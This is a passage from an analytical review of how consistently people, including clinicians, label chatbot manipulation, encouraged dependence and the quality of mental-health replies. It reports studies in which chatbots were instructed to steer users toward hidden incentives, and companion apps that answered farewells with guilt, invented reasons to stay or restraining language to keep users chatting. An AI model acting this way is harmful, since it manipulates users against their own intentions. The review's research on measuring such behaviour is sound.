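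A single round of labels cannot distinguish the two cases, but a second round from the same people can. If each annotator answers "yes" with 60% probability each time, she will repeat her own answer on 52% of the replies, as often as she agrees with someone else. If the split reflects stable views, she will still agree with others on 52% of the replies but will always repeat her own answer. Real annotators sometimes change their minds. In earlier work on metaphor, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman asked people to revisit their annotations after four to eight weeks, and the annotators withdrew some of them. The researchers take these to be hard items that people had resolved inconsistently. They argue against using such items to compare algorithms, because current theory cannot determine the correct label. They contrast this with medicine, where even the hardest diagnosis presumably has a true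 answer.

The ceiling also depends on whether the judge is told whose opinion it has to predict. If annotators' views are stable and the judge is given a particular annotator's view, it could match her every time. A judge that has to give everyone the same answer cannot exceed 60%. The 60% limit comes from using one label for people who disagree, so some researchers instead score judges against the whole distribution of human answers.

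## Annotation studies of manipulation and encouraged dependence

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first datasets of manipulative dialogue, came from film scripts. It defined mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Three students from a group of 17 read each dialogue and decided whether it contained manipulation. If so, they could choose up to three of eleven techniques. Fleiss' kappa for the yes/no question was 0.596.

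The students were unanimous on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues and split 2–1 on the rest, so any two of them gave the same answer about 82% of the time. At that level of agreement, the best possible judge would match a single student on between 82% and 90% of the dialogues. Calculating kappa from the published counts gives almost exactly the reported value, which suggests that the reported kappa covers only the 4,000 dialogues kept after a quality review. The researchers had prepared 4,876 for annotation. If the review removed dialogues because their labels looked unreliable, agreement on the full set would have been lower.

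The dialogues were also far more likely to seem manipulative than ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues searched the scripts for 175 phrases that often occur in manipulative talk, and trained a classifier to find more manipulative dialogues. To train it, they asked GPT-4 to flag manipulative dialogues, then checked 1,378 of its flags themselves and accepted only 464. In the finished dataset, the students' majority vote was "manipulative" for about 70% of the dialogues.

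*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from the reality show *Survivor* rather than films, because contestants have good reasons to manipulate each other. It treated manipulation as a deceptive tactic for controlling or influencing thoughts and emotions for personal gain. Five students labelled 220 conversations, about half of them manipulative, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429. If that figure refers to the yes/no question of whether a conversation was manipulative, pairs of students gave the same answer about 71% of the time on average.

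The students found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigning innocence. A likely reason is that anger and shaming are visible in the words, while recognizing the other three depends on facts outside the text. A contestant who says "I never told anyone about the plan" could be lying to manipulate the others or truthfully defending herself, and a transcript of one conversation may not show which.

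People who write a label scheme can still disagree when they apply it. For *CLAIM* (2025), four researchers labelled 1,063 courtroom dialogues using eleven techniques they had drawn from earlier work, with some help from language models. When they independently labelled 100 of the dialogues again to check their consistency, alpha for the techniques was 0.41.

### Chatbots instructed to manipulate

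When the manipulator is a chatbot, researchers can set its goal. In the experiment behind *The Hidden Puppet Master*, GPT-4o gave everyday advice to 1,035 people under six sets of instructions, four of which included a hidden incentive. The paper defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to only six (35.3%), but alpha was 0.61.

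The two figures are compatible because this version of alpha counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The annotators could therefore differ by a point on most conversations and still largely agree about which were worse. Agreement was also easier because the sample mixed conversations with and without hidden incentives, and the combined ratings separated the two groups almost perfectly. A sample of subtler cases would probably have produced a lower alpha. With only seventeen conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of identical scores runs from about 17% to 59%.

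The same annotators also rated how far the chatbot pursued its hidden incentive. They gave identical scores to 13 of the 17 conversations, and alpha was 0.80. They presumably knew what the incentive was, so they only had to check whether the replies pushed towards it. To rate manipulation, they also had to decide whether the influence was hidden from this particular user and whether it exploited a weakness, and they could still disagree about these even if they knew the incentive.

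The chatbot's instructions can't simply replace human labels either. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) generated conversations in which they told a chatbot to use manipulation tactics, to persuade a simulated user, or just to be helpful. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, in its review of earlier work, reports that they found manipulation often appeared even under seemingly benign prompts. Labeling each conversation by its instruction would miss those cases.

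Agreement was lowest in a study of subtle manipulation in single answers, *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025). It defined manipulation as actions designed to influence beliefs, desires or emotions for reasons beyond truth-telling. A small language model answered 130 questions in three ways: normally, under an instruction to manipulate subtly, and under the same instruction with its internal activations shifted towards honesty. Three crowd workers per question picked the most and the least manipulative of the three answers. Alpha was 0.20 for the rankings, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.27. For single choices, such as which answer was the most manipulative, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.04.

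Eshuijs and colleagues say the agreement score was low because subtle manipulation is ambiguous and because the choices were lopsided. Workers rated the instructed answer as more manipulative than the normal one 72% of the time, which makes chance agreement high. However, two workers agreed on only 59% of these comparisons, and chance alone would produce 60%, so this isn't the kappa paradox, where raters agree on nearly everything and still get a low score.

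An alpha of zero doesn't mean the workers were guessing. If they had been, they would have picked the instructed answer half the time. Suppose the instructed answer is the more manipulative one in every pair, and each worker notices this 72% of the time and makes independent mistakes. Alpha measures whether raters distinguish some items from others, so it would be zero here because every item has the same right answer. The rankings probably did better because they include the difference between the instructed answers and the other two.

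Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four of their 13 categories of manipulation because the normal answers often already contained the same manipulation or the instructed version was too subtle. In the study's main validation result, which covers the remaining 90 questions, the workers collectively rated the instructed answer as more manipulative 92% of the time. Individual ratings favoured it 77% of the time. If three workers each picked it with that probability, regardless of the question, a majority would pick it on 87% of questions. The 92% is good evidence that the instruction worked in general, which is all the team use it for, but weak evidence about any particular answer. Scoring a judge on individual answers requires evidence about each answer.

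### Why agreement was high for farewell messages

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reported much higher agreement. The researchers studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion on one of six apps, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies per app, 1,200 in total. They defined emotional manipulation as emotionally loaded messages that appear when the user signals an intention to leave and that try to override that intention.

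Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- offering a reason to stay, such as a photo or a secret
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user leaves
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- using language that restrains the user, such as grabbing her arm

Alpha was 0.91 for replies from Chai, between 0.97 and 0.99 for four other apps, and 1.00 for Flourish, a wellness app. The Flourish figure is weak evidence of the coders' reliability because they found no manipulative replies there. When both coders give every reply the same label, expected disagreement is zero and alpha is strictly undefined. The other values are still very high. Across the five apps other than Flourish, 37.4% of replies contained at least one of the tactics.

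Several features of the design made this agreement possible. Every reply came right after the user said goodbye, so the coders always knew that the user wanted to leave. The tactics describe how the reply responds to the goodbye, so the coders didn't have to guess what the company or the chatbot intended. Most of the tactics are also visible in the wording. For example, any reader can see that "You're leaving already?" suggests the user is going too soon.

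De Freitas and colleagues also decided in advance what counted as manipulation, so the coders didn't have to judge that themselves. The definition includes "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of ordinary politeness and many people would hesitate to call manipulation. That remark belongs to the most common tactic in their data, which made up 34% of the manipulative replies. An alpha of 0.99 therefore shows that two people can recognise these tactics, but not that they would agree that each tactic is manipulative.

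The coders also had the advantage of having co-written the study and developed the six categories by reading the replies, so they had probably already discussed many of the difficult replies. Someone who knew only the written definitions might agree with them less often. The team analysed only replies on which both coders agreed, but this can't have changed the results much. If the coders' decision was yes or no, an alpha of 0.91 for Chai corresponds to about four disagreements in 200 replies.

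A later experiment with 1,161 participants gives evidence that the labelled tactics affect people. De Freitas and colleagues had a chatbot answer a farewell with one of five tactics or a neutral goodbye. Participants stayed longer after each of the five tactics than after the neutral goodbye. They stayed an average of 98 seconds after a reply that hinted at something more to come, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral one.

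Broader manipulation labels don't necessarily correspond to changes in belief. *The Hidden Puppet Master* applied prompts from earlier detection studies to its own conversations and compared the labels with how much participants' beliefs had changed. The correlation was −0.022 for the *MentalManip* prompt and 0.039 for the *CLAIM* prompt, neither statistically significant. The labels came from GPT-4o rather than from people, and a text can be manipulative without changing anyone's mind. Still, a judge could match human labels for manipulative wording very well and be little help to a developer trying to identify which conversations influence users most.

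### Labels related to dependence

The closest evidence on encouraged dependence comes from labels for behaviours that may lead to it. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied 14 ways in which chatbots present themselves as human-like or build a relationship with the user. They note that expressions of empathy and attachment may foster dependence, but they did not label dependence itself. To check their judges, they had 37 professional raters label a sample of 924 single turns, three raters per turn. The raters saw the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and answered yes or no for each behaviour.

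The table shows four of the behaviours. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows how lopsided the answers were.

| Behaviour | Average agreement | Alpha | Share of the less common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a personal history | 87.5% | 0.616 | 21% |
| Validation | 69.9% | 0.265 | 29% |
| Empathy | 55.6% | 0.111 | about 50% |
| Explicit reference to a human–AI relationship | 95.6% | 0.101 | 2.5% |

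Empathy and explicit references to the relationship have almost the same alpha for different reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when one answer is much more common than the other, alpha can be low even if raw agreement is high. This applies to references to the relationship, which raters very rarely reported, but not to empathy, for which yes and no were about equally common. Raters agreed on empathy 55.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

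When one rater saw a reference to the relationship in a turn, a second rater saw one in the same turn only about 12% of the time, so the low figure for these references isn't only a statistical effect. The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement, because they described each conversation as one between two people. A rater who believed that would have had trouble recognising a statement about the relationship between a person and an AI.

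*DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark of manipulative design patterns in chatbots, includes a user retention category, for which Cohen's kappa between human labels and each of three model judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.72. The range was 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful content and 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy. These figures measure agreement between people and judges, so they can't show how often two people would agree about user retention. A judge can match each of two people more often than they match each other, as the perfect judge in the previous section illustrates.

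### Why one reply is not enough to label dependence

Some replies openly invite the user to depend on the chatbot. *The Hidden Puppet Master* gives the example of a lonely user whose chatbot offers to be "the one place you come to". A rater can label that sentence without knowing anything else about the user. Most replies that might encourage dependence are less explicit, such as "I'm glad you told me" or "I'm here whenever you need to talk." These are harder to label from the text alone, because a chatbot could say them while helping someone through a bad week or to someone who now consults it every night instead of her friends.

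Two raters who disagree about such a reply may be imagining different users. As the first section explained, a single reply can't show what the user now puts second to the chatbot, so reading it more carefully won't settle the disagreement. Raters would need the earlier conversations and ideally some knowledge of the user's life outside those conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five-turn conversations and found that, for most of the behaviours, over half of the first appearances came in the second turn or later. Once a chatbot had shown one of the behaviours, it was more likely to show others in the following turns. A benchmark that tests only the first reply would miss many cases. The study's human raters saw one turn at a time, so they could label each behaviour but not how it built up over the conversation.

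Labels for single replies can't be reliably combined into a label for the whole conversation. Suppose a rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and a 20-reply conversation counts as encouraging dependence if any reply is flagged. If the mistakes are independent, 64% of harmless conversations would be flagged. Requiring several flags would reduce the false alarms, but it would still miss conversations that encourage dependence through replies that are each acceptable on their own. To check a judge that assesses whole conversations, a developer needs people to label whole conversations.

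### Does agreement fall when raters have to infer more?

The results so far suggest that people agree less when they have to infer more, since raters can see farewell tactics but have to infer users' dependence. The best way to test this with existing data is to compare labels within a study, because the raters and the agreement statistic stay the same.

In the most detailed comparison, by Ibrahim and colleagues, the five labels for fairly concrete claims all have higher alphas than the other labels. These five cover having a past, having personal relationships, moving around, having a body and sensing things, and their alphas range from 0.353 to 0.616. Alpha ranges from 0.233 to 0.307 for the labels about an inner life (emotions, sentience, agency and desires), and from 0.101 to 0.265 for the four labels about how the chatbot relates to the user, including empathy and validation. However,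 the grouping by concreteness was imposed after the fact, and some labels are more lopsided than others.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, agreement was higher for pursuit of a hidden incentive than for manipulation, as the explanation predicts. The students' difficulty with denial and feigned innocence in *SELF-PERCEPT* is also consistent with it. So are the results of *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a small study of chatbots as creative partners in which three researchers labelled 24 of their own chat sessions. Kappa was highest (0.630) for "tone policing", which the researchers thought had clear markers. It was lowest (0.111) for sycophancy, but they attribute that to the raters answering yes in almost every case.

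Other results don't fit as well. The annotators in *The Hidden Puppet Master* also rated how far the chatbot personalised each conversation to the user, which seems easier to see than manipulation. They gave identical scores equally often for both, but alpha was only 0.46 for personalisation and 0.61 for manipulation. A visible feature can be hard to rate on a five-point scale if nobody has specified how much of it counts as a 3.

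Lists of tactics don't reliably produce agreement either. Eshuijs and colleagues gave their crowd workers short descriptions of 13 types of manipulation, and agreement on single choices was still close to zero. *The Hidden Puppet Master* has a list of 17 tactics, and its two annotators chose the same tactic for 54 of 98 turns, with an alpha of 0.47. Some of those tactics are similar. For example, citing leading Harvard researchers counts as an appeal to authority, while mentioning top executives counts as borrowing prestige. Two annotators could agree that a reply relies on someone else's reputation and still choose different labels.

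How much raters must infer therefore explains part of the pattern, but the number of options and how clearly they differ also matter. In the farewell study, coders had to infer little, used a short list that they had written themselves, and looked at only one situation. We can't tell from the study's high alpha which of these mattered most. A direct test would give the same farewell replies to new raters, asking some to identify which of the six tactics appear and others only whether each reply is manipulative.

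Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence. The table lists the main figures.

| Study | What raters labelled | Raters | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Manipulation, yes or no | 17 students, three per item | 4,000 film dialogues | Fleiss' kappa 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Manipulation | Five students | 220 reality-show dialogues | Fleiss' kappa 0.429 |
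| *CLAIM* | Manipulation techniques | Four authors | Manipulative dialogues among 100 from courtrooms | Alpha 0.41 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Degree of manipulation, 1 to 5 | Two trained annotators | 17 chatbot conversations | Alpha 0.61 |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Ranking of three answers by manipulation | Three crowd workers per question | 130 questions | Alpha 0.20 |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Six farewell tactics | Two authors | 1,200 chatbot replies | Alpha 0.91 to 1.00 |
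| Ibrahim and colleagues | 13 human-like or relational behaviours | 37 professional raters, three per turn | 924 chatbot turns | Alpha 0.10 to 0.62 |

The first and fifth rows come from different tasks, so they don't show that people recognise manipulation more easily in films than in chatbots. The students decided whether dialogues that had already passed a filter were manipulative, while the crowd workers ranked three answers to the same question. The definitions also differ. Wang and colleagues require a benefit to the manipulator, whereas Eshuijs and colleagues require only a motive other than telling the truth. Flattery meant purely to cheer someone up could therefore count as manipulation only under the second definition.

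Kappa also depends on the mix of items, because it falls when one label is rare, as in the first section's example. Two annotators who are each right about 90% of replies and make independent mistakes would have a kappa of 0.64 if half of the replies were manipulative, as in the *Survivor* data. If 5% were manipulative, which is closer to what a developer might find in ordinary use, their kappa would be 0.25. A developer therefore can't use the kappas for films and reality shows to predict how consistently the same students would label everyday chatbot conversations.

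## How far clinicians agree on supportive replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found poor agreement among three certified psychiatrists on all eight qualities in its rubric. A developer who finds that students and crowd workers disagree about a chatbot's replies may therefore not get more consistent labels by hiring clinicians, despite their training.

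The team first wrote 90 messages from imaginary users. The messages covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions or encouraging someone to keep drinking. They varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one version, the user hints that an after-work routine has become "elaborate", and in another, the user admits to drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered the 90 messages, giving 360 replies.

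The psychiatrists, called A, B and C here, had 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience. In a 90-minute calibration session, they reviewed the rating scales, discussed what the scores meant, practised on replies from outside the study and talked through their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. Every reply received eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

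| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean score: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
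| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All the single-rater figures are below 0.40, and Jafari and colleagues call reliability below that level poor. For empathy and validation, only about 20% of the variation in one psychiatrist's scores reflects real differences between replies. Psychiatrists often disagree about patients' diagnoses too. Jafari and colleagues point out that in field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

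The empathy scale has no score for too much validation. A 4 requires several validating statements and reassurance, and a 5 requires deep understanding and compassion. A reply that took the user's side in a quarrel could get a 5 if it was warm enough. The study therefore shows how far psychiatrists agree that a reply is empathetic enough, but not how far they agree that it is too validating.

To see which replies divided the psychiatrists most, the team calculated the average distance of each reply's three scores from their mean. This is 0.44 if two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 3, and 0.67 if they give a 3, a 4 and a 5. It averaged 0.602 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. The other six categories ranged from 0.461, for ADHD, to 0.495.

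Jafari and colleagues describe this as greater disagreement where the stakes are higher. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small and each category has only 36 replies. They report a p-value of 0.018 for the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD. However, this is one of the largest gaps among the 45 possible pairs of the ten categories, and a gap that large is more likely to arise by chance somewhere among 45 pairs than between two categories chosen in advance.

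### Strictness and the negative alphas

Much of the disagreement came from stable differences in strictness. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than Psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The boundaries score covers how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. On this measure, C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2, while A's scores were all 3, 4 or 5.

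Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But alpha can be negative even if nobody ranks the replies in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, so neither rates any reply above another. They always disagree, whereas two scores drawn at random from the pool would match half the time, so alpha is about −1.

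C's boundary scores come close to this case. When A gave a reply a 4, C gave it a 2 96% of the time, which the team present as evidence of fundamentally different standards. But C also gave a 2 to 89% of the replies that A did not score 4, so knowing whether A gave a 4 barely helps predict C's score. A's and C's standards did differ, but mostly by a fixed amount that hardly depended on the reply.

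Differences in how strictly raters scored account for about two thirds of the variance in the boundary scores, as roughly estimated from the published averages and score distributions. Without those differences, the single-rater ICC would rise from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still poor.

Strictness affects the ceiling for a judge in the same way as leniency in the second section. A perfect judge could correlate with three-person averages at about 0.47 if different psychiatrists of this kind rated different replies, but at roughly 0.7 if the same three rated every reply, as they did here. If a judge instead had to match one psychiatrist's exact scores, always answering 2 would match C on 92% of replies and A on none.

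Averaging the scores doesn't produce a meaningful reference label here either. If psychiatrists A and B give a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3.3. The closest score on the scale, 3, describes a mildly over-directive reply with a partial disclaimer, and none of the three thought the reply fit that description.

### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. They concluded that the scores reflected three legitimate clinical outlooks.

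Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided direct harm generally passed, even if it had limited therapeutic use. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a very cold or generic reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. C emphasised culture and development, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

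On boundaries, A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave high scores only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few replies did. C reasoned that a chatbot has no information about how isolated its users are, whom they can consult or what they will do next.

These outlooks would probably lead to different judgements of the invented reply to the woman whose sister hadn't answered. A might pass it because nothing in it is dangerous. B might like its warmth but ask whether it encourages her to talk to anyone else. C might object that the chatbot assumes what sisters owe each other and promises always to be there without saying that it is a chatbot.

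The scores match the clinicians' outlooks less closely than the interviews suggest. C was much stricter than B only on boundaries and empathy. Their averages for relevance were almost the same, at 3.69 for C and 3.76 for B. If C's strictness came from concern about culture and context, it should be clearest on relevance, where the top score requires context-specific detail.

Jafari and colleagues also describe C as seeing the most harm in the replies, because C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors. But in their rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm and a 5 for likelihood means no chance of it. If the three psychiatrists followed the rubric, C saw the least harm and B saw the most, although A put safety first. The psychiatrists may well hold the views they described, but those views don't predict the harm scores in the way the paper claims.

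The psychiatrists also may not always have treated the factors as separate. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901, compared with 0.397 for A and 0.051 for C. The team take this as a sign that the psychiatrists had different ideas about how the factors relate. C's low figure is unsurprising, since a score that is nearly always 2 can't vary much with another score. B's figure may be high because B based both scores on an overall impression of each reply.

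### Whether the disagreement is irreducible

Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists disagreed about principles and that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement. They doubt that further calibration would help, because the three had already discussed the scales and longer discussion might produce conformity. They also doubt that a correct answer exists, and B likewise said that no blood test can identify a good response.

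A gap in the boundaries scale could explain part of the disagreement more simply. A reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. No score describes a reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep and refers the user to a professional. C could reasonably choose 2 because the disclaimer is missing, while A could choose 4 because the referral is there.

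Splitting the scale into separate questions would remove that ambiguity. A and C would probably agree on whether a reply identifies the chatbot as an AI, recommends professional care or offers a diagnosis. They would still disagree about whether every reply needs a disclaimer, but a developer could decide that openly in the judge's instructions. The judge would then apply the rule, and its accuracy wouldn't depend on which psychiatrist had supplied the label.

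Some of the disagreement comes from missing information. B explained that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same reply, so even psychiatrists with the same outlook could disagree. The team noted that longer conversations might add context but could also introduce new disagreements.

The design makes it hard to separate these causes. With one psychiatrist per outlook, the study can't distinguish a clinical philosophy from a personal habit of giving low scores. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show whether they would give the same scores a month later. The interviews came after the ratings and included questions about why someone's rating had differed, but people can give a coherent reason for a score even if that reason didn't produce it.

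A stronger test would be to recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and ask them to state that outlook before they rate anything. If psychiatrists who shared an outlook agreed with each other much more than with the rest, the explanation would have good support. Jafari and colleagues recommend a version of this, in which experts declare their clinical framework before they start.

The replies may also have been too similar in quality. All four models usually avoided harmful advice, and the average scores for severity and likelihood of harm were above 4.3. Such low variation reduces ICC, as the first section explained, and can make agreement look worse than it is. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), the four raters reached a single-rater ICC of 0.82 on the main scale, which covers stages in a model's recognition of a problem. But alpha was nominally negative for four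 models that never left the first stage, even though these were among the models on which the raters agreed most.

That study also had one harsher rater, who averaged 2.47, while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Reliability stayed high because the replies differed much more than the raters did. In the psychiatrists' study, low variation is a good explanation for the near-zero alphas on harm, but it can't account for the boundary scores, where A and C were 1.69 points apart on average.

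Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the replies. The average distance between the psychiatrists' boundary scores and their mean was 0.921 for GPT-5's replies and 0.758 for Grok-4's. For empathy, the psychiatrists disagreed more about Grok-4's replies than about the other models'. A reliability figure from one chatbot's replies may therefore not apply to another's.

Jafari and colleagues make a good case that values contributed to the disagreement, since A and C gave incompatible answers about what a chatbot must disclose. They don't show how much disagreement would remain after a clearer scale, more information about the user and another round of practice. They call their result an existence proof that other panels need to replicate. This claim is more modest and better supported than the claim that the disagreement is irreducible.

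### Panels that gave a single verdict

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed on whether a ChatGPT reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health problems, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on AI. The company described their reliability as "fair". It did not give separate agreement figures for the three topics, so the range doesn't show whether clinicians find emotional reliance harder to judge than suicide risk.

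OpenAI gave no chance-corrected statistic either, and did not report what share of the replies clinicians found undesirable. Agreement of 71% to 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if that share was half, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if it was one fifth. The word "fair" doesn't show which is closer, because it means 0.40 to 0.59 on the ICC scale Jafari and colleagues use and 0.21 to 0.40 on a common kappa scale.

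The raw agreement is still enough to estimate a ceiling on judge accuracy with the formula from the second section. Where agreement is 71%, a judge scored against one of these clinicians could match at most 71% to 82% of the labels. Where agreement is 77%, the ceiling is 77% to 87%. A reported accuracy of 95% against a single clinician on the same replies would therefore be suspicious.

Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*. Three clinical evaluators rated 267 replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including empathy and safety. The researchers then relabelled scores of 1 or 2 as "inadequate" and scores of 3, 4 or 5 as "adequate or better". All three evaluators gave the same label 96% of the time on average.

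Rahman and colleagues also report that at least two of the three raters agreed on 100% of the replies, and treat this as a sign of robust reliability. With three raters and two labels, at least two must always agree, even if they choose labels at random, so the figure is not evidence of reliability.

The 96% agreement isn't corrected for chance, and hardly any replies seem to have been inadequate. The team's system had already revised the replies to improve them. One of the clinicians gave the revised replies an average safety score of 4.98, so at most two of those scores could have been 1 or 2. All three evaluators agreed on safety 98.84% of the time, which means they split on about three replies. If one evaluator dissented on each of those and all three found the rest adequate, Fleiss' kappa would be slightly below zero.

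Some of the published figures also conflict. Before revision, 10.1% of the replies reportedly had a safety score of 3 or lower, and the average was 4.95. With that many low scores, the average couldn't exceed 4.80. The number of inadequate replies is therefore uncertain, but the agreement figure gives little evidence that the clinicians could identify the same ones.

Merging scores can also hide disagreement that matters. If one clinician gives a reply 3 for empathy and another gives it 5, both scores count as "adequate or better". The top score is for replies that fully validate the user's feelings, so merging could completely hide a dispute about whether the validation was excessive.

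### Panels that checked separate criteria

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to simulated teenagers, splits the judgement into 22 criteria. These include checking for suicidal intent after recent self-harm, not diagnosing mental health conditions and not encouraging emotional dependence. Clinicians helped revise the criteria over 11 rounds of discussion and scoring.

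To check the labels, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, 10 in a first round and 20 in a second, with three clinicians per conversation. For each criterion, a clinician decided whether it applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met it, partly met it or missed it. This produced three labels for each of 658 conversation-criterion pairs. Agreement among the clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.55.

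At least two of the three clinicians agreed on 612 pairs, or 93%. On the other 46 pairs, all three must have chosen different answers from the four available. One said, for instance, that the criterion didn't apply, another that the chatbot had partly met it, and the third that the chatbot had missed it. A majority vote can't supply a reference label for those pairs.

In most of the 658 pairs the criterion didn't apply, so the alpha of 0.55 largely reflects whether clinicians agreed about that, rather than about the quality of the replies. Deciding that a conversation about homework contains no disclosure of abuse is usually easier than deciding whether a chatbot did enough to discourage dependence. Mock and colleagues don't break alpha down by criterion, so it doesn't show how well clinicians agreed on dependence.

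The clinicians had trouble with "partly met" because it was hard to tell a partial failure from a complete one. They also disagreed about how actively a chatbot should look for danger. If a teenager says she is tired of everything, one clinician might want the chatbot to ask about suicide immediately, while another might worry about raising a subject she hadn't mentioned. The group concluded that what counts as clinically safe can be quite subjective, and tried to set workable standards.

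Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values, priorities and assumptions, much as the psychiatrists' study does. But they cite Jafari and colleagues for that explanation and did not test it separately, so their paper doesn't count as a replication.

*DistressBench* (2026) offers the best comparison of agreement on overall verdicts and on specific criteria, because the same three clinicians judged replies both ways. They rated 492 chatbot turns for safety on a three-point scale and answered yes or no to whether each reply was fit to send. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. When the clinicians checked narrower criteria, they agreed on 92.8% of those about disclaimers, 85.9% of those about moralising and 75.1% of those about recognising distress.

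These percentages exaggerate the improvement, because most answers were the same. Kappa was 0.274 for disclaimers and 0.206 for moralising. For recognising distress, the published agreement and base rate imply a kappa of about 0.34, the highest of the three, even though raw agreement was lowest on that criterion. All three are well above 0.05, which suggests that specific questions helped, although the overall verdicts and the criteria may differ in how lopsided the answers were. The researchers found that clinicians disagreed about recognition when the user's distress was subtle.

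### Features that go with higher agreement

Concrete criteria have the best support. The *DistressBench* clinicians agreed more on specific criteria than on whole replies, and the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries partly because their scale combined disclaimers, referrals and overstepping in one score. Narrow criteria make it easier to see where clinicians disagree, but someone still has to judge whether subtle distress is present or whether a criterion applies.

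Using fewer categories raises raw agreement almost automatically, but the evidence that it improves agreement beyond that is weak. In *DistressBench*, going from three categories to two barely changed kappa, although the two questions weren't identical. The result also depends on where researchers divide the scale. If Jafari and colleagues had used the same division as Rahman and colleagues, A would have rated every reply adequate on boundaries and C would have rated at least 92% of them inadequate.

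The effect of repeated calibration is harder to assess. The *SAFE-Teen* clinicians had two rounds and reached a higher alpha than the psychiatrists did after one session, but they also had different criteria, conversations and answer options. Mock and colleagues report that the second round helped clinicians apply the rubric, but they don't give an agreement figure for each round. The clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reached still higher chance-corrected agreement, 0.77, on a rubric limited to suicide risk. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of practice. A study could do so by having clinicians rate a new set of replies after each session and comparing them with a group that received only the written instructions.

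Calibration can also raise agreement by teaching clinicians what the researchers want. For *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, the researchers went over practice ratings with each clinician individually and explained the rubric's "expected coding decision". This is a sensible way to get consistent labels for 107 rubric items. If six clinicians agree after that training, their agreement shows that clinicians can apply the rubric consistently. Testing whether clinicians agree with the rubric's decisions would require ratings from others who had not received the training.

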